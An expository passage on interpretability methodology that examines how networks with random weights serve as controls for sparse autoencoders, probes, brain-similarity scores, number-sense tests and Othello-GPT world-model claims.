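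Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores on random networks. The first is that text is already sparse, because any given word or topic is rare, and random layers preserve this sparsity. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz + noise, where z is a sparse list of concepts and D holds their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder could still find z. The second explanation is that random layers make activations sparser than their inputs. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and pure noise through a small random network, autoencoders needed fewer active latents to describe the output than the input at the same accuracy. They found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in transformers.

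Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did find differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automated scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) applied autoencoders to chess models and found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that a word is. The problem may therefore be worst for language, where one word is already an interpretable feature.

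### Autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. In the preprint *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. They also ran a test on artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each data point. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, matching the numbers used to make the data. They counted one of the original directions as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle).

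In the more realistic version, some features occurred thousands of times more often than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. Under the frequency distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder could explain over half the variance while missing all the others.

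The simpler version, in which all features were equally common, is stronger evidence. Three of the autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 out of 3,200. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different sets of 20 can add up to nearly the same point, so good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the original set. TopK, however, recovered 99.9% of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on the number of active latents.

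The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random baselines, mainly on activations from a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They trained three baselines, each with one part fixed at or near its random starting values. The first fixed the decoder directions. The second let each decoder direction change, but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder weights, so chance largely determined what each latent responded to.

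They report that the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing test picks the latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language its people speak, stay the same.

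Each of those baseline figures is from the baseline that did best on that measure. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
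| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on both probing and editing. The baseline with the best probing score did badly at editing, and the one with the best editing score was six points behind on probing. Across all the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per condition, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines equal the trained autoencoder.

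An edit that does nothing also gets an editing score of about 0.5. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the others stayed the same, and such an edit fails completely on the first part and does nearly perfectly on the second. On the language model Llama-3-8B, one of the partly random autoencoders explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained one. In a later layer of Gemma, every autoencoder scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the trained ones, so a close match there shows only that the test did not work for any of them. In the layer shown in the table, the trained autoencoder scored well above 0.5, and the random decoder exceeded 0.5 by only about a quarter as much.

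The remaining baseline, whose decoder stays near its random start, matched the trained autoencoder on editing and came within two or three points on interpretability. This decoder is less random than the baseline's name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction chosen by training, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of containing any given feature's exact direction, but it can still contain a direction fairly similar to it. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to a new direction to about 0.3. Editing fell only to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, which supports their main point that these measures can be high even when the directions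 are largely random.

For probing, they suggest the dictionary's size is part of the reason. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. This is the same selection problem as picking the best of twenty probes, but with a much larger pool.

### Uninformative scores and meaningless features

These results challenge how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, but they do not show that the autoencoders find nothing. Heap and colleagues first circulated their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title is about the metrics, which is closer to what the experiments support. They explicitly do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture what training adds. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their findings a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

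If a trained and a random network both score 0.8, we can't tell from the score whether training produced the features. The random network's features may still be real, since the latent for "lat" does track those letters. But an accurate description of the activations doesn't show that the network learned something. The entropy measurements, however, suggest that some of the trained network's features are learned and abstract.

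Results from the partly random autoencoders need a different interpretation because the underlying language model was trained. If a latent with random encoder weights responds to words about kindness, the trained model may well have given those words similar activations, and almost any way of dividing up the activations would then pick up some of that similarity. The interpretability score is then evidence about the model, but it does not show that the autoencoder has found the model's own units.

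Only the artificial data directly support the stronger claim that the features are wrong, because the true features were known and most of the autoencoders missed them. It is uncertain how far this result carries over to language models. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real concepts. On real activations, TopK lost its advantage, and partly random versions of it came close to the fully trained one.

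Korznikov and colleagues consider the defence that latents may be meaningful in groups even if single latents are not. They reply that even with the best five latents per concept, the trained autoencoders led the best baseline by only about 3 to 7 points. In the table the scores are 0.85 and 0.80, so the baseline made about a third more errors. This lead is modest, but it is larger than the lead for single latents, as the defence would predict. Practical tasks are another way to test the method, and Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders.

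### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain whose signal was significantly related to the task. The analysis divided the brain into many small volumes and tested each one, but did not correct for the fact that some would pass by chance.

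*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT with random weights. It tested many correlations between the network's activations and the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some had p < 0.05. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove such false findings. It would not help with the cases described above, in which the effect is real and far above chance but equally large in a random network. In those cases the researcher has compared the result with chance, although the claim is about the effect of training.

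The paper's proposal is to state the alternative and test against it. The researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and records a score, then runs it on B networks drawn from the alternative, for example with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of alternative networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them does as well.

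The paper tested three probing results against 100 random networks. Sentiment probes did much better than chance at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Part-of-speech probes were distinguishable from those on random networks only in the middle layers. The paper also tested the claim that language models contain a map of the world, using a probe on a small Pythia model that predicts the latitude and longitude of named places. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the embeddings passed through random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more. This supports a weaker version of the claim, in which much of the map is in the embeddings and the later layers add to it.

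The same test would take a lot of computing time for sparse autoencoders. Each one in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on a single high-end graphics processor, so twenty random comparisons would take about ten days. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

Besides random weights, controls can use shuffled labels or partly trained networks, and each tests something different. Randomising cannot test some rival explanations, as a small example from the paper shows. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal units, A and B. Its output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. One researcher switches B off, sees that the network still works, and concludes that A does the job. Another switches A off and concludes that B does. Either explanation fits the network's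 behaviour perfectly and could easily beat a random network. To test them, the researchers have to set each unit to 1 in turn while X is 0. The output becomes 1 both times, which contradicts both explanations, because each predicts that one of the units has no effect.

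## Which untrained network to compare with: vision models and the brain

Besides the architecture, a researcher building an untrained network has to choose the size of the random weights and the settings of any normalisation layers. They can also keep some structure from the trained network or train the control on something useless. These choices matter most when the untrained network appears to do better than the trained one, as it has in several comparisons of vision networks with the brain.

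Many of these comparisons concern V1, the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Several teams have reported that networks with random weights match V1 about as well as trained ones, or better. That would suggest that early vision depends much more on architecture than on learning. In the preprint *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, Leutenegger (2026) retested a result of this kind from their own earlier work and traced it to how the analysis scaled the data.

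### Two ways to compare a network with V1

Leutenegger used two public collections of brain scans. In THINGS, three people each saw 720 pictures of objects once. In the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), eight people each saw the same 515 scenes three times. The scans give a response for every voxel, a small block of brain tissue. The main network was a small image classifier trained on tiny photographs, and Leutenegger compared V1 with the output of the network's first block, which has 32 filters.

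Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether images that produce similar patterns in the brain also produce similar patterns in the network:

1. For each pair of images, correlate the two patterns of voxel responses and subtract the result from 1. This is the pair's dissimilarity in the brain.
2. Do the same for the network, using each filter's average output over the image as the pattern.
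3. Rank the pairs by dissimilarity in the brain and in the network, and correlate the two rankings.

The other measure, ridge regression, predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the network's outputs, with a penalty on large weights. The score is the median, across reliable voxels, of the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fitting.

The two measures gave opposite results. On THINGS, the untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the trained one by RSA (95% interval 0.018 to 0.042), a large gap given that all the networks' average scores lay between 0.008 and 0.053. By ridge regression on a 4 × 4 map of each filter's output, the trained network scored 0.086 and the untrained one 0.043. On NSD, the ridge scores were 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one, and the trained network scored higher in all eight people.

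### Batch normalisation in an untrained network

The network contains batch normalisation, a step that rescales the output x of each filter:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the filter's mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network updates running estimates of μ and σ², which it later uses to process new images. A newly built network has no estimates yet and starts with the defaults μ = 0, σ² = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, so the step leaves x almost unchanged.

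Suppose a random filter's outputs average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the default statistics, they still average 3 after normalisation. Researchers can calibrate the network by passing some images through it to estimate μ and σ², without changing any weights. The normalised outputs then average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An uncalibrated network therefore differs from a trained one in both its weights and its normalisation, and either could cause a gap between their scores.

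In Leutenegger's comparison, the untrained network that beat the trained one was uncalibrated. In one of the three people, it beat the trained network by 0.028 on RSA, but the calibrated and uncalibrated networks differed by more than that, 0.047. Their ridge scores differed by only 0.002, partly because the ridge procedure standardises every feature before fitting. When Leutenegger also standardised each filter's output before RSA, the two untrained networks' RSA scores differed by 0.002, and the trained network was ahead by 0.015.

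### A pattern shared by every image

The scaling of the brain data mattered too. Some voxels respond strongly to every image and others weakly, so all the response patterns have a common part. Suppose images A, B and C produce the patterns 2p + a, 2p + b and 0.5p + c, where p is the shared pattern and a, b and c are specific to each image. Suppose also that p, a, b and c each have length 1, average zero across voxels and are uncorrelated with one another. The correlation between A and B is then 4/5 = 0.8, and between A and C it is 1/(√5 × √1.25) = 0.4. The dissimilarities are 0.2 and 0.6, and they differ only because C produces the shared pattern more weakly than B does, since a, b and c are equally unrelated.

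An uncalibrated network also has a shared pattern, because its filters have different average outputs. If the researcher leaves both patterns in, RSA largely compares two sets of response strengths. Subtracting each voxel's mean within a scanning session removes most of the brain's shared pattern. The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's, using single presentations of each image.

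| Scaling of voxel responses | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Standardised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Standardised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Standardising over the whole experiment did not remove the shared pattern in THINGS because each person saw all 720 images in one session, and that session's average differed from the average of the whole experiment. In NSD the images were spread over 30 sessions. Before downloading the NSD data, Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would pull ahead on the unscaled data, and it did so in all eight people.

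The untrained network was no better than the trained one at matching which images produce strong responses in V1. On THINGS, their correlations with response strength were 0.128 and 0.124, respectively. But response strength dominated the untrained network's dissimilarities more than the trained network's, and it also dominated the brain's when the shared pattern was left in. Removing this structure from both the network and brain data changed the NSD difference from +0.116 to −0.009. On THINGS, the same correction left a difference of +0.021, which Leutenegger could not explain.

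Leutenegger also ran 28 distinct combinations of scaling and distance measure on each dataset. On THINGS, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the trained one, and 14 had intervals that included zero, so an author free to choose among these analyses could have published a result in favour of either network. On NSD with its standard scaling, none favoured the untrained network, 13 favoured the trained one, and 15 had intervals that included zero.

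### The smallest detectable effect

Failing to find an advantage is informative only if the study could have found one. Leutenegger therefore estimated the smallest true difference that the planned test would probably detect (the smallest detectable effect) before running the main ridge analysis.

The test used five seeds. If neither network is better, each seed's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs are equally likely. The test gives p = 1/32, about 0.031, if the untrained network does better on all five seeds. Any other result gives at least 2/32, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a pilot, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.0082 from seed to seed, and simulations gave a smallest detectable effect of 0.014.

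If the differences follow a normal distribution, a true difference of 0.014 gives each seed about a 95.6% chance of a positive result. The study therefore had roughly an 80% chance (0.956⁵) of getting positive results from all five seeds and detecting a difference of that size. The reference effect, taken from the first version of the earlier preprint, was 0.044, about three times as large, so the test would almost certainly have detected it. Instead, the untrained network scored lower for every seed, by an average of 0.021 to 0.045 depending on how much spatial detail the analysis kept.

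The differences of 0.014 and 0.044 can only be roughly compared, because the first is in ridge scores and the second is in RSA scores. The plan was also not publicly registered, Leutenegger had already seen some of the results, and 24 of the study's 88 advance predictions failed. The ridge result on NSD, which comes from different people and different images, is better evidence that the trained network scored higher.

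Even so, neither network predicted V1 as well as two simple maps of brightness and local contrast, computed directly from the images. In the 4 × 4 analysis, the maps scored 0.106 on THINGS and 0.417 on NSD. The trained network's lead over the untrained one may therefore mean only that its outputs preserve brightness and contrast in a more useful form. A baseline built from image statistics tests this possibility better than an untrained network, which cannot rule it out.

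### Place cells in networks that never navigate

Neuroscientists have found place cells, border cells and head-direction cells in and around the hippocampus. Place cells are active when an animal is in a particular location, border cells when it is near a wall, and head-direction cells when it faces a particular way. Many neuroscientists regard these cells as the basis of an internal map. One research team looked for similar units in networks that recognise objects in photographs and have no navigation task.

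The team moved a virtual camera through a square area of a simulated laboratory, taking 24 views at each of 289 locations, and passed every view through a network. They classified the network's units with criteria from neuroscience. A border unit, for example, had to be much more active near a wall than in the middle of the area. Many units met at least one criterion, and a large share responded to both place and direction. Networks with random weights also contained such units.

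Linear regressions on the activations of both trained and untrained networks predicted the camera's location, direction and distance from the nearest wall with much smaller errors than guessing, even when fitted on only 30% of the locations. This makes sense because views from neighbouring positions look alike, and a random network usually turns similar images into similar activations. Some units will then happen to be most active in one part of the room.

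The team next removed the units with the strongest place, border or direction responses and refitted the regressions. Predictions hardly changed, even when the team removed a large proportion of the units, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest regression weights worsened predictions more, but the remaining units still allowed some prediction.

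These results show that random networks contain information about location, which the regressions can extract. They also show that a network can contain place-like units without training or a navigation task, so finding such units is weak evidence that a system has learned a map. The removal results show that location can be read from many different sets of units. They don't show that an animal can do without its place cells, because the networks never used location for anything and the researchers fitted a new regression after each removal. The guessing baselines ignored the images, so they don't show how much of the location could have been read directly from the pixels.

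### Shuffled labels and artificial images

Untrained vision networks also contain units that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. In the preprint *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an unusually wide range of comparison networks to find out what training adds. They showed the networks pictures of 1 to 30 black and white dots, then trained linear probes to read the number of dots and the proportion that were white. The table gives the percentage accuracies for AlexNet, an image classifier. Chance is 3.3% for number (30 classes) and 14.3% for proportion (7 classes).

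| Training of the network | Number | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 69.2 |
| Photographs with correct labels | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Photographs with shuffled labels | 4.9 | 23.9 |
| Photographs without labels | 21.4 | 78.7 |
| Random noise without labels | 5.9 | 27.5 |
| Striped gratings without labels | 18.7 | 57.1 |
| Computer-generated patterns without labels | 20.1 | 81.7 |

Ordinary training on labelled photographs improved the reading of proportion by 13.7 points over random weights and by 59 points over shuffled labels. The first difference is the effect of training this architecture from its starting weights, and the second is the effect of correct labels when the photographs and training procedure stay the same. A researcher who ran only the shuffled-label control and reported the 59 points as the effect of training would overstate that effect more than fourfold.

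Training on shuffled labels made the network worse than no training. When a network can only memorise its labels, training does little to preserve similarities between images. The probe's average error on number was 9.2 dots, compared with 7.5 for always giving the middle answer, so this control is easy to beat. Cho and colleagues also shuffled only part of the labels. As they shuffled fewer, the arrangement of number and proportion in the activations moved gradually from the fully shuffled result, past that of the untrained network, towards that of ordinary training. A network can therefore resemble an untrained one on these measures even though training has changed it a great deal.

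The networks trained without labels learned to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same image. The training procedure was the same for each set of images, so differences between these networks reflect the images. Training on noise gave poor results, but training on computer-generated patterns gave about the same results as training on photographs, so photographs are not necessary. For number, however, networks trained without labels on photographs did no better than networks with random weights.

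The test also affects how much training appears to add. When a probe chose which of two pictures contained more dots, the untrained network scored 84.5% and the one trained on labelled photographs 85.4%. Cho and colleagues then asked which picture had the higher proportion of white dots, using pairs in which that picture contained fewer white dots. The untrained network scored 49.9% and the trained one 60.6%. Despite its score of 49.9%, the untrained network does have information about proportion, as its 69.2% in the table shows, but in a form that this readout could not separate from the count.

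The network trained on noise scored 72.5% on the conflicting pairs, well above the network trained on labelled photographs. But on pairs without a conflict, it scored 52.3%, compared with 78.9% for the network trained on photographs. Reporting only the conflicting pairs would have made the noise-trained network look like the best of the three.

### Weight scale and wiring

Probes can also be sensitive to the scale of the random weights. If a network's activations are a hundred times smaller, a linear probe needs weights a hundred times larger to give the same output, and a penalty on squared weights becomes 10,000 times as large. The probe may then fail although the information is present. In Cho and colleagues' study, the classifiers that compared pairs of pictures received unscaled activations. On an untrained DeiT vision transformer, these classifiers scored 50.0% on both the conflicting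 and the non-conflicting pairs in three tests, so they probably gave the same answer for every pair. Yet the same network reached 73.8% on an easier comparison of number. Very small differences between its activations could explain this.

Standardising the activations before fitting the probe removes much of the problem. Another remedy is to draw random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, as Heap and colleagues did in their study of sparse autoencoders. The trained network then differs from the random one only in how training arranged its weights, not in their overall size.

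An untrained network can retain much more structure than this. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (Niimi, 2026), a preprint, used a published model of the fly's visual system. The model's 45,669 cells are connected according to the connectome, the wiring diagram of a real fly brain. Training had adjusted only 734 numbers to make the model estimate motion in films. For the untrained control, Niimi kept the wiring and reset those numbers to their starting values.

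A classifier then had to distinguish the model's responses to real film clips from its responses to clips with two neighbouring frames swapped. Niimi measured success with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and got 0.73 for the trained model, 0.54 for the untrained one and 0.56 for simple pixel statistics. The difference between the trained and untrained models is good evidence that training mattered, because their wiring was identical. It can't show whether the fly's wiring helped, and Niimi doesn't claim that it did. Testing that would require training the same model with its connections scrambled.

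### Several seeds

The scores of untrained networks also vary from seed to seed. For AlexNet, Cho and colleagues used 20 random seeds and compared each untrained network with the trained network that had the same starting weights, so differences in those weights did not bias the comparison. For ten of their twelve architectures, they had only one untrained and one trained network. One of these architectures, DenseNet121, scored 97.4% untrained and 96.8% trained on an ordinary comparison of number. With only one network of each kind, the 0.6-point gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that training made DenseNet worse.

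Leutenegger's repeated seeds show how much the result depends on the network's starting weights, but not on the people in the scanner or the images they saw. Controls with different seeds can also be very similar. Niimi's five untrained fly models differed only in 65 biases, one for each cell type, drawn at random from a narrow range. The five were almost guaranteed to agree closely, so their agreement is little evidence of how other untrained networks would perform.

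## Othello-GPT: inferring a world model from a game with 64 squares

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A game record lists only the squares the players chose, so a reader has to work through all the flips to know a disc's colour.

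In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games and claimed that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Othello-GPT became a common test case in the argument over whether language models learn "world models" or only surface patterns in text.

### Training and probing

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or the board. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random.

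On new games, the synthetic network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that included only three of the four possible opening moves. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

A network might produce legal moves by rules of thumb, without representing the board internally. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes on each layer to classify every square as empty, black or white, and repeated this on a network with random weights. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong, as a range over the eight layers.

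| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Synthetic games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

The lowest error rate, 1.7%, came from probing the seventh layer of the network trained on synthetic games. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2% on that layer of the randomly initialized network. The hidden-layer probe evidently could not compute the disc flips from the scrambled move information in the random network's activations, so the 24.5-point difference is good evidence that training contributed to the probe's accuracy.

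### Empty squares

Each move fills one square, so after n moves 60 − n of the 64 squares are empty. A probe that always answers "empty" is therefore right in a share (60 − n)/64 of cases, which is 78% after ten moves and 16% after fifty. Over moves 1 to 59 the average is 30/64, or about 47%. A study that probed only the first ten moves could report 85% accuracy from this default answer alone. Li and colleagues give the figure for always answering "empty" as 52.95%, which is its error rate. (One of their footnotes gives an error rate of 47%, which appears to be the accuracy.)

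The random network did much better than this default answer, with an accuracy of 71 to 75%. The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied. A probe that used only this information and guessed the colours of the discs would get every empty square right and about half of the others, for an accuracy of 47 + 26.5 = 73.5%. The random network's score is therefore roughly what one would expect if its activations preserved which squares had been played and almost nothing about colour.

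The linear probes on the trained networks were only a few points better. Their overall score doesn't guarantee three working classes, since a probe that never answered "white" could also reach about 73%. An error rate of 1.7% does, because even if every error fell on a white disc, the probe would still get about 94% of the white discs right. Black and white are therefore both contributing classes. "Empty" may not be one, because a probe on the random network can probably identify empty squares almost perfectly.

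### Editing the board

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different board. If x is a layer's activations and L is the probe's loss when the desired board is taken as correct, each step of the edit is

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. They edited one square at a time, at the latest move, in every layer from the fourth onwards. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves.

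Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both scored against the edited boards. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the edited board, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Those boards cannot have appeared in training, so memorised positions do not explain the result. An unedited network is usually a weak control, because almost any disturbance changes a network's output. It is more acceptable here because an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a specified board.

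### Mine and yours

Because linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same synthetic network but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). On 1,000 held-out games, the best linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels. With the old labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a hidden-layer probe reached 98.7%.

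A small example shows how the labels could matter so much. Suppose one activation is +1 when a disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". A disc that stays black then gives +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is to move. A linear probe for "black" cannot assign a useful weight to this activation because its sign flips every turn, but a probe with a hidden layer can combine it with information about whose turn it is.

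Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's internal board by adding a fixed direction to the activations, with no repeated optimisation. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 for both without an edit. These results make it unlikely that the new labels were just a lucky choice among many. Linear probes had failed earlier because of the labels used, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent or even hard to read.

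Their untrained control is less useful. A linear probe on a random network scored only 34 to 37%, far below the 71 to 75% in the earlier study, and Nanda and colleagues do not explain the difference. Always answering "empty" would score about 47%, and their own baseline, which gives each square its most likely colour at that point in the game, scored 61.8%. A probe that scores below a constant answer was probably not fitted properly, perhaps because the random activations were very small. The 73.5% for identifying occupied squares and guessing their colours is a more sensible floor.

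They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are surrounded by discs, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in these positions (0.112 errors, compared with 1.988), so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

### A definition with conditions

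Whether all this amounts to a "world model" depends on the meaning of the term. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experimenters can test. Let w be the state of the world and α(w) the observation of it that the network receives. The network's first layers, f₁, turn the observation into activations, and its remaining layers, f₂, turn those into an output. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that, to a good approximation,

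g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In Othello, w is the game so far, α lists its moves, φ gives the board, and g is the linear probe. The functions have to be simple because a powerful enough g could compute the board by itself.

A successful probe is enough to meet this definition, so it admits many trivial cases. Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude them:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function computes it directly from the input.
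- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function computes it from the network's output.
- It is *causal* if it predicts some varying aspect of the output, which researchers can check by intervening.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some states of the world.

A linear function of the moves can determine whether an Othello square is empty, so under the first condition that part of the board does not count as learned. Such a function cannot in general determine a disc's colour, because colour depends on the flips. Where the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest testing the condition with a random function from inputs to activations, such as an untrained network. Othello-GPT passes this test by a wide margin with hidden-layer probes.

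The second condition probably holds too, because even a perfect list of legal moves fits many different boards. The edits satisfy the third condition, but they don't show that the board fully determines the output, a stronger property that Li and colleagues call causal completeness. In their terms, a network that also relies on shortcuts has a world model that explains only part of its behaviour.

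The definition is deliberately minimal. It requires only that the activations represent the current state, so the network need not be able to simulate what an action would do. Performance doesn't count either, so a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table has no world model.

### Two routes to the same board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judge a world model by behaviour. They say that a network has recovered a world if, from every state, it accepts exactly the sequences of moves that the world allows. A network that predicts every next move correctly meets this standard, but one that is nearly always correct can fall far short of it. Their example is a game with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A network that always gives each column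 a probability of 1/7 carries no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states.

They propose two stricter tests. The compression test takes two openings that lead to the same board, samples 30 continuations that the network would accept after one opening, and checks that it would also accept them after the other. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them. The distinction test takes two different boards and finds the continuations that the network accepts for only one of them. It then compares these with the continuations that are legal for only one of them. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinctions that the network makes.

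Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to both of the original Othello networks. They also ran a detour test, in which they replaced some of a network's moves with other legal moves and checked whether it could still finish the game legally. The last column shows how often each network succeeded when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced at random.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with detours |
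|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not given |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The synthetic network passes every test. The championship network fails, even though probes of its hidden layers had classified up to 90.6% of squares correctly. Its compression score may be unfairly low, because the order of opening moves in human games can carry information about the players, and a good predictor might then reasonably predict different continuations from the same board. This objection doesn't apply to the detour test, which counts only illegal moves. But the synthetic network was trained on about 180 times as many games, so the comparison can't show whether random play or the amount of data explains the different results.

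In a transformer trained on directions for the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan, a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the compression score was 0.10, and with 10% random detours only 8% of the network's routes were valid. A transformer trained on random walks had a probe score of 99% and a compression score of only 0.50, yet the same detours didn't reduce its share of valid routes. A poor compression score therefore doesn't always mean fragile behaviour, which is unsurprising because a single bad continuation out of 30 is enough to fail the test.

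### Learning new tasks about the board

A network could represent the board and still not use it when learning a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and training networks further on a small set of games with those labels. They repeated this with many labellings and compared the networks' predictions on other games. A network that generalises by board should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same board, and should often make different predictions for different boards.

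They scored both properties for five architectures (RNN, LSTM, transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2), with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. Each network started the new task either pretrained to predict Othello moves or with random weights.

| Architecture | Same board, random start | Same board, pretrained | Different boards, random start | Different boards, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
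| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

For the transformer, pretraining on Othello made no difference to the first score and lowered the second. The other architectures became more consistent about identical boards but distinguished less between different ones. The test can detect a benefit. In a simpler world, where an agent moves along a line of five positions, pretraining raised both scores for every architecture except the transformer.

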